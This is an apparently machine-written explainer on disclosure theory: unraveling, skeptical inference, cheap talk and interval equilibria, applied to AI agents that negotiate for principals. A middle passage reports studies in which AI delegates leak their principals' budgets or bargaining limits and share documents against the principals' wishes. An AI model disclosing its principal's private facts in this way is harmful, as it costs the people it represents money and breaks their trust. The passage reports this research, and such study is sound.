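# When AI agents can prove facts about their principals: does private information unravel?

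## Private information, proof and unprovable claims

A party to a deal or a dispute has private information when it knows something relevant that the other side does not, such as a buyer's budget, an insurance applicant's health or a state's military strength. Since the early 1980s economists have modeled how much of this information its holder reveals when free to speak or stay silent. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered facts that the holder can prove. They argued that the other side treats silence about such facts as bad news, so the holder may end up revealing everything, which economists call "unraveling". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) considered claims that nobody can check, and studied how much a better-informed party with interests of its own would still convey.

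Both lines of work now apply to AI agents that negotiate for people and organisations. The person or organisation is the *principal*, and an AI agent that deals with others on the principal's behalf is a *delegate*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's model Claude bargained for 69 employees in a week-long office marketplace. They made 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and consulted no human once trading had begun. One buyer's delegate opened its search for a bicycle by announcing that it had up to $100 to spend. Few human buyers would have started by stating their budget, but the announcement probably revealed little because every participant had the same $100 budget.

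### A request for the heating bills

Suppose a tenant and a landlord each send a delegate to bargain over a flat. The tenant's delegate knows the highest rent the tenant would pay, and the landlord's delegate knows what the flat cost to heat last winter. The tenant's delegate offers a signed statement from a bank to prove that the tenant's income covers the rent, and asks for the heating bills in return. The landlord's delegate declines. The tenant's delegate must now decide what to infer about the flat from that refusal.

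The landlord's refusal to show the bills suggests that the flat is cold, since a landlord with low bills would have shown them. Other possible reasons for refusing weaken this inference, by an amount that depends on how common they are. The landlord may have lost the bills or may think they are nobody else's business. The bills may also show that the flat stood empty for part of the year, which no landlord wants to tell someone who is haggling over the rent.

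In game theory, the party that holds private information is the *sender*, and the party that hears the message and then acts is the *receiver*. The landlord's side is the sender on heating and the tenant's side is the receiver, but the roles are reversed on the tenant's budget. The sender's private fact is its *type*. A small model needs only two types, warm and cold, and two actions for the receiver, sign or walk away. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) uses a similar model for laboratory experiments. Its sender always wants the same action, which in this example is signing, while its receiver wants the action that fits the type.

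Suppose that signing for a cold flat costs the tenant €600 in heating and discomfort, and that turning down a warm one costs €400 in further searching. The tenant's delegate knows that 40% of flats like this one are warm, which gives it a *prior belief* of 40%. Signing then has an expected loss of 0.6 × 600 = €360 and walking away has one of 0.4 × 400 = €160, so the delegate would walk away. It would sign only if it thought the flat was more than 60% likely to be warm, so the landlord's delegate has to raise its estimate above that level. If the prior were already above 60%, the landlord would not need to say anything.

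How a message changes the receiver's beliefs depends on what the receiver expects each type to do. Suppose 40 out of 100 flats are warm, and the tenant's delegate expects owners of warm flats to show their bills three times in four and owners of cold flats never to show them. The delegate then expects to see bills for 30 of the warm flats, and none for the other 10 or for the 60 cold ones. If an owner stays silent, the delegate should lower the chance that the flat is warm from 40% to 10 in 70, or about 14%. This is called *updating*, and it follows Bayes' rule.

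The "three times in four" was only a guess about other people's behaviour. Modellers have to explain such a figure, and they do so by looking for an *equilibrium*, a state in which each side does its best given what the other does, and beliefs match behaviour. If a tenant's delegate trusted every unproved assurance of warmth, the result would not be an equilibrium, because profit-seeking landlords with cold flats would give the assurance too, and the belief that assured flats are warm would be false. When several types send the same message, so that the receiver cannot tell them apart, they are *pooling*.

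If no type sends a certain message in equilibrium, there is no behaviour from which to infer who sent it, so the theorist has to supply a belief. A common choice is *skeptical inference*, which means reading a silence or a vague message as coming from the type the sender would least like to be taken for. For example, a landlord who doesn't prove that a flat is warm is assumed to have a cold one, and a tenant who refuses to prove a budget is assumed to have a large one, since the landlord would then ask for more rent.

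### Evidence, cheap talk and commitment

So far "message" has covered both evidence and cheap talk, which work quite differently. *Evidence* is a message that a sender can send only if it is true, so the sender may leave things out but cannot lie. A bill with the energy supplier's digital signature comes close to this. *Cheap talk* is a message that has no direct effect on payoffs and that nobody can check, such as an assurance that the flat is lovely in January. Fréchette and colleagues keep the payoffs the same in both cases and change only which messages each type can send. The owner of a cold flat can send the message "warm" under cheap talk but not under evidence. Every type can stay silent under both rules, so a receiver can never tell what silence means from the message alone.

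A *binding commitment* restricts what a party will do later. The landlord's delegate might bind its principal to pay any heating cost above €1,200 a year. This guarantee can be informative even though it doesn't directly prove anything about the flat, because it costs an owner very little if the flat is warm and a lot if it is cold.

The word "commitment" has other uses in this literature. Fréchette and colleagues use it to mean that a sender fixes a rule for reporting before learning the facts and cannot revise the rule afterwards. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes cryptographic commitment schemes, in which a sender fixes a value without giving the receiver any information about it, and later reveals it in a way that guarantees the value has not changed. These schemes do not bind anyone to a course of action.

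Evidence and commitment can also work together. The landlord in the example might gladly show the heating bills if the tenant's delegate could not then use the empty months to push down the rent. *Conditional disclosure* means revealing a fact only if the other side is bound to a stated use of it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) formalize this in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. Each player submits a device that determines, based on the other players' devices, whether to reveal the player's type and how to act. The type is not revealed to players whose devices fail to meet the conditions for disclosure.

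How finely a sender can cut its evidence matters as well. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, separate two cases, taking the type to be a number *v* between 0 and 1:

- With *simple evidence* the sender can prove the exact value *v* or say nothing. They compare this to a website that offers a choice between "track" and "do not track".
- With *rich evidence* the sender can prove that *v* lies in any interval [*a*, *b*] that really does contain it. The exact value and complete silence are the two extremes.

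If the flat cost €1,140 to heat, a landlord with simple evidence can either prove that exact figure or disclose nothing. A landlord with rich evidence could also prove that the cost was under €1,200, or between €1,000 and €1,500. The distinction matters only when there are at least three types, since in the two-type example the only true statements about a warm flat are "warm" and "warm or cold". A receiver who sees proof that the cost was under €1,500 will still wonder why the landlord did not prove it was under €1,200. In Ali and colleagues' model, receivers draw conclusions from what the sender withholds as well as from what it shows.

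### What makes a claim provable

In a model, the rules of the game stop the sender from lying. In practice, people have relied for centuries on seals, notaries, auditors and courts to prevent lying. Three newer tools matter particularly for software.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The landlord's delegate could use one to prove that the total on a signed bill is under €1,200 without revealing the total or the months in which nobody used the heating. The proof covers only the signed bill, so the tenant still has to trust the supplier's meter. The tenant can also see which statement the landlord chose to prove, even though the underlying data stays hidden.

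A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, says enclaves are meant to protect data while a program is using it. Two delegates could run inside an enclave, read each other's documents, and reveal only the rent they agreed on.

Both principals should know which program is running in the enclave before relying on it. The hardware therefore issues an *attestation*, a signed statement identifying that program. The two sides still have to check beforehand whether the program is any good. The hardware itself is also a concern. In its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI names enclaves and remote attestation as the field's main mechanisms, and says that risks remain for users even where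 providers follow all of its guidelines.

Zero-knowledge proofs provide rich evidence. Enclaves with attestation are better suited to conditional disclosure, because the agreed program can enforce the condition.

### Why AI delegates sharpen the question

A human estate agent can show a heating bill, but she cannot prove what the landlord told her in confidence or what she intends to do next week, and she cannot make herself forget a document she has read. Software may be able to do all three. DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that computer systems could be much better than people at letting others see how they work inside and at binding themselves to complex conditional promises.

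Their extreme case comes from Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work on "program equilibrium". Two players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Instead of choosing a move, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. A program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and betrays otherwise, is a best reply to itself, because a player who switches to a program that betrays will be betrayed in return.

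In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton described such abilities as beyond the systems of the time. That has partly changed. In the experiments of *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write strategies as Python programs and exchange code before play, and some of the programs parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. But each side reads only a short program that the other model wrote. The model itself consists of billions of numerical weights, and a counterpart would learn much less from reading those about what the model will do.

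In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on future AI systems with general abilities, Clifton suggests that two such systems could also copy themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them send back only the information needed to reach a bargain. The copies could then be deleted, whereas a human envoy would return knowing the other side's secrets. Clifton is cautious about how soon this will work, because early systems may lack the skill to scrutinise one another, or the time to do so while rivals press ahead. Some facts may also be impossible to prove. For example, if the only way to learn how hard a party would fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of it, no compact certificate could prove the answer. Each side would still have to verify that the copy it inspected was genuine.

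### The delegate and its principal

All of these models treat the sender as one party with one set of interests, but a delegate is a second party and may disclose what the principal would keep private. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loyal Agents* that developers usually train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that a reply can be honest and useful to the person asking while costing the principal money. In one of their rental negotiations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints. To measure such leaks, they have a second model that has never seen the private record reconstruct the principal's facts from the delegate's reply. They then score how much it recovered, weighting more damaging facts more heavily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had a leakage score of 37%.

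An agent that leaks its principal's limit, the worst terms the principal would accept, can lose the whole gain from bargaining. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested a simple rule-based negotiator that captured on average 70% of the gain available above that limit. When Liu added a single sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the gain fell to zero. The 17 openly available language models tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. The scripted counterparty in this test is harsher than most, since it offers exactly the stated limit and never moves from it. It also believes the stated limit, whereas a warier opponent might suspect a bluff, because a limit named in conversation is cheap talk. Proof of the limit would remove that doubt.

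A delegate can also bargain well but go against its principal's wishes. A tenant might save €50 a month by proving an income, but still not want the landlord to see a bank statement. A delegate told only to get the lowest rent would hand the statement over. The usual disclosure models leave out this preference, because their senders care about the terms of the deal and reveal whatever improves them. Liu separates bargaining well from following the principal's wishes. In 28% of the test situations, the delegate needs the principal's consent before it shares certain documents, and in 47% the principal forbids any mention of one sensitive fact that would be tempting to use.

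## A seller who can prove quality: why silence gives way

In the simplest disclosure models, the principal cares only about price, and the delegate does what the principal would do. Suppose the principal is selling a used van. An inspector has graded it from 1 to 5, and the delegate holds the signed certificate. A van of grade *k* is worth *k* thousand euros to any buyer. Buyers know that the five grades are equally common and that every seller has a certificate, but they learn a van's grade only if the delegate shows them the certificate. The seller charges as much as a buyer will pay, so the price equals the value the buyer expects.

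If every delegate held its certificate back, every van would sell for the average, €3,000. A delegate with a grade 5 van could then get €2,000 more by showing the certificate, and one with a grade 4 van could get €1,000 more. Buyers who expect this will conclude that a van without a certificate is grade 1, 2 or 3, and will pay €2,000 for it. That is too little for the owner of a grade 3 van, who had no complaint at €3,000. The reasoning continues until only the worst vans are left:

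| Grades still silent | Price of a van without proof | Grades that do better by proving |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | €3,000 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | €2,000 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | €1,500 | 2 |
| 1 | €1,000 | none |

A buyer can work through the whole table before meeting a seller, so the steps don't have to play out in the market. In any group of silent sellers with different grades, the best van is worth more than the group's average, so its owner has a reason to prove its grade. The starting proportions don't change the end point. If 96% of vans were grade 5 and each other grade made up 1%, a van without proof would initially be worth €4,900. Owners of grade 5 vans would gain only €100 by proving their grade, but they would do so if proof were free. A van without proof would then be worth €2,500, and its value would keep falling as owners of the next-best vans proved their grades. A fee above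 €100 for proof could keep the process from starting.

The same result follows in one step if the buyer skeptically assumes that any van without proof is grade 1 and offers €1,000 for it. Owners of grade 2 to 5 vans then do better by showing their certificates, while the owner of a grade 1 van gains nothing by doing so. Only grade 1 vans go without proof, so the buyer's assumption is correct.

Buyers can interpret vague statements in the same way. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may print any true label or none. Buyers assume an unlabeled box is empty. They take "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven". Likewise, a van seller could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the grade is at least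 4 while hiding the rest of the inspection report, but buyers would still conclude that the grade is 4.

### What Grossman and Milgrom proved

Grossman thought the result fairly obvious for competitive markets, where good sellers will always separate themselves from bad ones. He therefore studied a monopolist whose customers buy only once, which gives the seller the strongest motive to mislead. These buyers have no record of how past statements matched past quality, so they work out what silence means from the seller's motives alone. The paper generalises a result he and Oliver Hart published a year earlier in an article on takeover bids.

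In the formal model, the sender has a type *t* from a set *T* and has rich evidence, meaning it can send any set *D* of types in *T* that contains *t*. Sending {*t*} proves the type exactly, while sending *T* amounts to silence. With five grades there are 31 non-empty sets, and each type can truthfully send 16 of them. The receiver sees *D* and acts on it, here by paying the expected value. In equilibrium, each side does the best it can given the other's behaviour, and the receiver's beliefs match what the sender does. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, also require the receiver to give weight only to types in *D*, so its beliefs never contradict the evidence.

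Let *P*(*t*) be the price that type *t* gets in some equilibrium. The seller can always prove the type exactly and receive *t*, so *P*(*t*) is never below *t*. But the price after each message is the average value of the types that send it, so *P*(*t*) averaged over all types equals the average of *t*. Since *P*(*t*) is never below *t*, the averages can match only if *P*(*t*) equals *t* for every type. Every seller therefore gets exactly what its van is worth.

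This averaging proof comes from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Grossman argues by contradiction. He supposes that two types send the same message, then shows that the better one must get less than it could prove it is worth. Milgrom describes the two arguments as essentially the same, but his setting differs. His salesman earns a commission, and the buyer decides how many units to buy at a fixed price per unit. The salesman has several pieces of evidence about the product and chooses which to report. Milgrom called this a "persuasion game" and meant it to cover courtroom battles and regulatory decisions as well as sales.

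Milgrom also had to rule out an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and the salesman says nothing useful. Neither can do better by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but a buyer who saw proof of excellent quality would not ignore it. He therefore required a *sequential equilibrium*, in which the buyer must respond sensibly to every report the salesman could make, including reports that no salesman makes in equilibrium. In every sequential equilibrium of his game, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase.

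The paper's more general contribution was a definition of good news. One observation is more favourable than another if it leaves the receiver with a better outlook on quality, whatever the receiver believed beforehand. This ranking also let Milgrom study a buyer who has time for only some of the data. Suppose an inspector scores ten aspects of a van and the buyer can take in only three scores. In equilibrium the seller reports the three best, say 92, 88 and 85. The buyer doesn't learn the other seven scores but concludes that none is above 85, so the selection isn't misleading.

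Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that, contrary to a common view, a decision-maker may not need to hear from rival interested parties, as in a trial, to get the truth. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons strategically and knows both the relevant variables and what the informants want. Without that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, although sufficiently opposed interests can make up for the lack. A skeptical buyer with this knowledge can therefore do without a second seller, and adding one may not keep a credulous buyer from being misled.

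### One fully revealing equilibrium, or only fully revealing equilibria

A game can have an equilibrium in which all private information comes out without this happening in every equilibrium. To show that one such equilibrium exists, it is enough to find a reading of silence suspicious enough to make concealment unprofitable. For all private information to come out in every equilibrium, as Ali, Kleiner and Zhang explain, every possible pool of types must contain one that strictly prefers to leave it.

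The flat from the previous section shows how one claim can hold while another fails. Suppose 70% of flats are warm, which is above the 60% the tenant's delegate needs to sign. Silence from all landlords is then an equilibrium, because the owner of a warm flat gains nothing by showing the bills. In another equilibrium, owners of warm flats show their bills and the delegate rejects any landlord who doesn't. The two equilibria involve the same preferences and evidence but different expectations.

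This cannot happen with the vans, because the price rises with every improvement in the buyer's estimate, so the best seller in a pool always gains by leaving it. Milgrom's buyer likewise buys a little more whenever expected quality rises. A signature is all or nothing, so the owner of a warm flat may gain nothing from proof if they would get the signature anyway. Many decisions that delegates will face, such as whether to admit an applicant or approve a supplier, are also yes or no, and evidence may never appear where the receiver would have said yes without it.

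In *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, Mathis (2008) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a fully revealing equilibrium to exist, and further conditions that are sufficient for every equilibrium to be fully revealing. His results also cover senders who can prove only some of what they know.

### The conditions

The argument for the vans rests on five assumptions, and much of the later literature consists of dropping one of them.

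- **Every type gains when the receiver thinks it higher.** Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, trace this to who controls the price. Grossman's informed seller sets it, and in Milgrom's model both sides take it as given, so the sender cares only about the receiver's estimate of average value. A shopper facing a seller who sets the price may gain from staying in a pool.
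- **Proof is free.** Grossman says outright that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and asks readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution" for that reason.
- **The receiver knows that the sender has proof.** Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If some sellers had no certificate, silence would have an innocent explanation.
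- **The receiver draws the skeptical inference.** A buyer who stopped after the first row of the table would pay €2,000 for a van worth €1,000, and real people may stop even sooner.
- **The sender can prove the fact on its own.** The landlord's heating bills may fail this condition, because they can also reveal the empty months.

The third assumption also requires the receiver to know what to ask for. Grossman's example is a house, which can have so many defects that a buyer may not know which to ask about, and going through them one by one would be expensive for both sides. He thought the case for a legal duty to disclose was strongest there. He saw no need for such a law where a few specific facts matter and proving them costs nothing, because a buyer can ask about those facts and draw conclusions from a refusal.

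Some departures from the standard assumptions barely weaken unraveling. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026), the sender investigates in secret and can then misreport the findings to a limited extent. The receiver is still as skeptical as the evidence allows and learns everything the sender discovered.

### A guarantee that leaves the secret intact

Some qualities are too complicated to prove. A garage may know how reliable a van is but be unable to prove it. In Grossman's second model, which deals with such cases, the seller offers a warranty against an event that anyone can observe, such as a breakdown.

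Suppose a van is worth €5,000 to the buyer if it runs and €1,000 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays the buyer the difference, €4,000, after a breakdown. A buyer with this warranty doesn't care how reliable the van is, and will pay €5,000 for it. After paying claims, the seller keeps, on average, the van's average value, which is €4,600 if the seller's vans break down 10% of the time and €3,400 if they break down 40% of the time.

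A seller cannot earn more by offering a lower price and a smaller warranty. Grossman assumes that the buyer dislikes risk, so a full warranty creates the largest total gain for the two sides to share. At €5,000 the seller already takes all of that gain. Any contract that earned the seller more would leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a buyer who works this out would refuse it. Sellers of every quality therefore offer the same contract at the same price.

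The buyer never learns the breakdown rate, so the information stays private. But the seller of unreliable vans gains nothing from keeping it secret, because the seller pays for the breakdowns. A principal with a fact that it cannot prove, or would rather not show, could have its delegate offer a similar guarantee. The result depends on the buyer being unable to affect the risk, because a breakdown warranty is much less attractive to offer to someone who drives badly.

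### Which type would nobody want to be taken for?

The skeptical reading is easy to find for vans, since no owner wants buyers to think the grade is lower than it is. Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, studied cases where the action a sender most wants the receiver to take varies with the sender's type. Consider a consultant who knows that a project needs between €1 million and €5 million. The client wants to fund exactly what the project needs, and the consultant always wants €1 million more than that. If the project needs €2 million, the consultant would like the client to believe it needs €3 million. The consultant would rather the client believe the truth than €5 million, because the truth is €1 million below the funding the consultant wants and €5 million is €2 million above it.

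This consultant does not always want the client to believe the highest possible figure, so the first of the five assumptions fails. But the consultant never wants the client to believe a figure below the true one. The client can therefore still read a vague statement as the lowest figure consistent with it, and the consultant still does best by proving the true figure.

*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a general way to find the skeptical reading. A sender whose true type is *t* gets a payoff of *v*(*s*|*t*) when everyone else believes its type is *s*. Type *t* wants to *masquerade* as *s* if *v*(*s*|*t*) is greater than *v*(*t*|*t*), its payoff when everyone else knows its true type. A *worst-case type* of a set is a member that no other member wants to masquerade as. Among grades 2, 4 and 5, the worst-case type is 2.

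A fully revealing equilibrium then has two requirements. First, every available message must have a worst-case type among the types that could have sent it, so that receivers can interpret it in a way that makes concealment unprofitable. Second, each type must have a message of its own for which it is a worst-case type, so that it can identify itself without attracting imitators. Hagenbach and colleagues prove that these requirements are necessary and sufficient when receivers attribute any unexpected message to a single type. The owner of a grade 4 van meets the second requirement by proving "at least 4", without having to prove the exact grade.

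Full revelation can fail when the masquerades form a circle. One of their examples, recast here with suppliers, is an adviser with a hidden bias. A client can choose supplier A, choose supplier B or keep the current one. The adviser has evidence about whether A or B is better, but privately favours one of them regardless of the evidence. An adviser who favours A but holds evidence for B would like to pass for someone with evidence for A. One who favours B but holds evidence for A would like to pass for someone with evidence for B. If the client reads silence as hidden evidence for B and chooses B, the adviser who favours B stays silent and gets that supplier. If the client reads silence as hidden evidence for A and chooses A, the adviser who favours A does the same.

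The client may still deter silence by keeping the current supplier. This works only if the client likes the current supplier at least as much as a random choice between A and B, and if every adviser would rather have the supplier they don't favour than no change. If either condition fails, some advisers will withhold their evidence.

Skepticism therefore requires the receiver to know what the sender wants, which fits Milgrom and Roberts's condition that the decision-maker know the informants' preferences. When a delegate refuses to show a document and its principal's aims are also secret, the other side may not know what to conclude. More evidence does not always help either. In another example in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, full revelation breaks down after the sender gains one additional true statement, because three types can make it and that set of three has no worst-case type.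 Extra evidence never causes this breakdown when there are no circles.

### Several parties with something to prove

Both sides of a negotiation often have private information. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) models several parties who can make certifiable statements before they play a game with one another. It gives sufficient conditions for all private information to be revealed, and examples in which some stays hidden.

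One of their applications is a market in which firms with privately known costs decide how much to produce. Suppose there are two firms, and the market price is €100 minus the number of units they produce in total. The second firm's cost is known to be €10 per unit. The first firm's cost is either €10 or €40, and the second firm produces less if it expects a strong competitor. The first firm's profit depends on both its true cost and what its rival believes:

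| First firm's true cost | Profit if the rival believes €10 | Profit if the rival believes €40 |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | €900 | €625 |
| €40 | €225 | €100 |

Whatever its true cost, the first firm earns more if the rival thinks the cost is low. The worst-case type is therefore a firm with a cost of €40. If the rival takes silence to mean a cost of €40, it produces 40 units instead of 30, so a firm with a cost of €10 prefers to prove it. If the rival's cost were private too, the same reasoning would apply to the rival.

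The framework of Hagenbach and colleagues covers games like this one, with any number of parties making public statements at the same time. If one party makes a vague statement when the others expected full disclosure, the others must all attribute it to the same type, whatever each of them privately knows, and act as if that type were the true one. The method also applies to committees that debate before a vote. If members' private information is independent and the same facts shift everyone's preferences in the same direction, a fully revealing equilibrium exists even though members disagree about how strong the case must be. DiGiovanni and Clifton use a similar setting for computer agents, but allow each agent to disclose different things to different counterparts.

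### Who gains and who loses

When nobody can prove a van's grade, all vans sell for €3,000, but when everybody can, each sells for its own value. Owners of grades 5 and 4 then gain €2,000 and €1,000, owners of grades 1 and 2 lose the same amounts, and the price of grade 3 does not change. The average price stays at €3,000, and buyers do not gain because in both markets they pay what they expect a van to be worth.

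The average stays the same only because the price moves one for one with expected quality. In Milgrom's game the buyer can use the information to adjust the quantity. Suppose the buyer gets 2*θ*√*q* − *q* from *q* units of quality *θ*. The best quantity is then *θ*², and the payoff at that quantity is also *θ*². Without proof the buyer acts on the average quality of 3, takes 9 units and expects a payoff of 9. With proof the buyer takes between 1 and 25 units, depending on quality, and the quantity and the payoff both average 11. On average, both the buyer and a salesman who earns a fixed commission per unit are better off with proof.

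A principal that doesn't yet know its van's grade may prefer a market in which nobody can prove grades. It would get €3,000 for certain in that market, whereas proof would give it an equal chance of each price from €1,000 to €5,000, which has the same average but adds risk. If the principal values money by its square root, a standard way to model dislike of risk, this is worth as much to it as a certain €2,811, so it would give up almost €190 to avoid the gamble. The stakes are higher in insurance, where a person who has not yet taken a medical test may prefer that no insurer could ever see the result. In the insurance market that Ali, Kleiner and Zhang study, some equilibria leave applicants worse off than if they had no means of disclosure.

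Once certificates exist, a single principal can't get back to the €3,000 price by ordering its delegate to keep quiet. If the delegate selling a grade 3 van has a rule of never showing the certificate, it gets €1,000, because buyers can't tell whether it is following a rule or hiding a bad grade. Throwing the certificate away doesn't help if the principal might have read it first. To get €3,000, the delegate would have to prove that its principal imposed the rule before anyone knew the grade, and that the rule is binding. Buyers would then learn nothing about the van from the delegate's silence. The rule has to be binding because a principal that later discovered it owned a grade 5 van would want to cancel it.

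## An adviser who can prove nothing: how vagueness survives

If the van sellers lost their certificates, every seller would claim grade 5 and buyers would go on paying €3,000. Sobel (2007) explains in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can inform a receiver only if different types of sender want different actions. If all types rank the receiver's actions in the same way, they all send whichever message leads to the action they all prefer. The sender and receiver also need some interest in common.

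The consultant in the previous section, who always wants to spend somewhat more on a project than the client does, meets both requirements. The consultant and the client both want to spend less on a small project than on a large one. Crawford and Sobel studied advisers of this kind who have no evidence. In their model, the adviser can convey some information, but only as a range.

### Why the client cannot believe exact figures

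Suppose a project needs between €0 and €150,000, with every amount equally likely, and the consultant always wants €7,500 more than the project needs. If the client believed exact figures, a consultant whose project needs €52,500 would ask for €60,000 and get it. The client could deduct €7,500 from every request, but the consultant would then add €15,000 to the need. No deduction works, because a consultant whose project needs €52,500 will say whatever gets exactly €60,000.

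Rougher statements can be believable if the sums attached to them are far enough apart. Suppose the consultant can only call a project small, medium or large, and the client pays €10,000, €45,000 or €110,000 accordingly. A consultant who needs €15,000 would like €22,500. Saying "small" brings €12,500 too little and saying "medium" brings €22,500 too much, so the consultant says "small".

The consultant switches from "small" to "medium" when the need reaches €20,000, because the preferred sum is then €27,500, halfway between the first two payments. The consultant switches to "large" at €70,000, when the preferred sum is €77,500, halfway between the last two. "Small" therefore means a need of up to €20,000, "medium" €20,000 to €70,000, and "large" anything above that. The average needs in these ranges are €10,000, €45,000 and €110,000, which are the sums the client pays, so neither side has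 a reason to change.

Each message covers an unbroken range of needs because, if a consultant prefers the larger of two sums, so does every consultant with a greater need. The messages can still sound precise, since consultants might name exact figures while the client treats every figure from €20,000 to €70,000 as "medium". A delegate that honestly reported a need of €60,000 would then get €45,000, because the client could not tell it from one that exaggerates.

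### How long the intervals are

In the standard version of the model, the type *t* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. If the receiver takes action *a*, the receiver loses (*a* − *t*)² and the sender loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Here *b* is the sender's *bias*, the amount by which the sender's preferred action exceeds the receiver's. In the example, one unit is €150,000, so *b* is 1/20.

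With squared losses, the receiver's best response to an interval is its midpoint. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from *r* to *s* and the other from *s* to *u*. The receiver responds to them with (*r* + *s*)/2 and (*s* + *u*)/2. A sender exactly at the boundary *s* wants the action *s* + *b* and must be indifferent between the two messages, so *s* + *b* has to lie halfway between the two actions:

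*s* + *b* = (*r* + 2*s* + *u*)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

*u* − *s* = (*s* − *r*) + 4*b*

Each interval is therefore 4*b* longer than the one before. In the example 4*b* is €30,000, and the three intervals are €20,000, €50,000 and €80,000 long. The client learns more from "small" than from "large". The consultant is always biased upward, so each higher interval must be long enough that claiming it would overshoot what a consultant whose true figure is just below it wants.

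If there are *N* intervals and the first has length *d*, their lengths add up to *Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and *d* must be positive, so *N* intervals are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

With *b* = 1/20, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. The first interval then has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 2/15, and the boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15. Even two intervals require 4*b* < 1, so the sender conveys nothing once the bias reaches 1/4, which is €37,500 for the consultant. A small bias still leaves considerable vagueness. If *b* is 1/100, up to seven intervals fit, but the highest covers more than a quarter of the range.

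The number of messages is finite in other versions of the model too. Sobel shows that if the sender's preferred action always exceeds the receiver's by at least some fixed amount, any two equilibrium actions must be at least that far apart, so only finitely many fit into a limited range. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these interval equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem with a correct proof.

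### Several equilibria from the same preferences

The consultant and the client could also settle on fewer messages. This table lists all three equilibria. For each side, "typical error" is the square root of the average squared difference between the sum paid and the sum that side wanted.

| Messages | Boundaries | Client pays | Client's typical error | Consultant's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
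| 1 | none | €75,000 | €43,300 | €43,900 |
| 2 | €60,000 | €30,000 or €105,000 | €22,900 | €24,100 |
| 3 | €20,000 and €70,000 | €10,000, €45,000 or €110,000 | €18,900 | €20,400 |

In the first row the client ignores whatever the consultant says, so the consultant has no reason to say anything informative. Game theorists call this *babbling*, and it is always an equilibrium of a cheap-talk game. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions that this example meets, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages if they compare equilibria before the sender learns its type. If they coordinate on that equilibrium, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer.

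Both sides prefer the third row, but that does not guarantee that they will reach it. Sobel discusses a test that could single it out, which an equilibrium fails if the lowest type would rather be identified. Here the lowest type is a consultant whose project needs nothing, who would like €7,500 and would get zero if identified. With three messages this consultant gets €10,000, which is better than zero, so the equilibrium passes. With two messages the payment is €30,000, which is so far above €7,500 that the consultant would prefer zero, so the equilibrium fails. In the standard case only the equilibrium with the most messages passes.

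Sobel describes two small changes to the game that, given some restrictions on strategies, lead to equilibria that pass this test. In one, a few senders always tell the exact truth and a few receivers always believe what they hear. In the other, senders lose a little by lying, an idea Navin Kartik develops in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. Either could apply to AI delegates, since developers usually train language models to be honest. A slight reluctance to lie would help rule out babbling, but it wouldn't make exact figures believable.

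### The same adviser with evidence

Now suppose the consultant has signed quotations that prove what the project needs, while the preferences and the bias stay the same. As in the previous section, the client can read any vague statement as the lowest need consistent with it, so the consultant does best by proving the exact figure. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium for every positive bias, including biases above €37,500, where talk without proof conveys nothing. The vagueness in the earlier game came from the lack of proof.

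Mathis explains why the same suspicion fails when the client has no access to evidence. A need of zero is the worst-case type in both games, so the client could read statements skeptically in either. But when consultants can only talk, those with smaller needs can send any message that a consultant with a larger need can send. If the client took every statement to mean a need of zero, consultants with large projects could not correct that belief, and it would be wrong most of the time.

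The evidence doesn't have to be exact. Sobel compares two weaker kinds:

- **Proof of a floor.** The consultant can prove that the need is at least its true amount. Full disclosure is then the only outcome. In any group of consultants who send the same message, the one with the greatest need gets less than that need and wants more than it, so this consultant does better by proving the floor.
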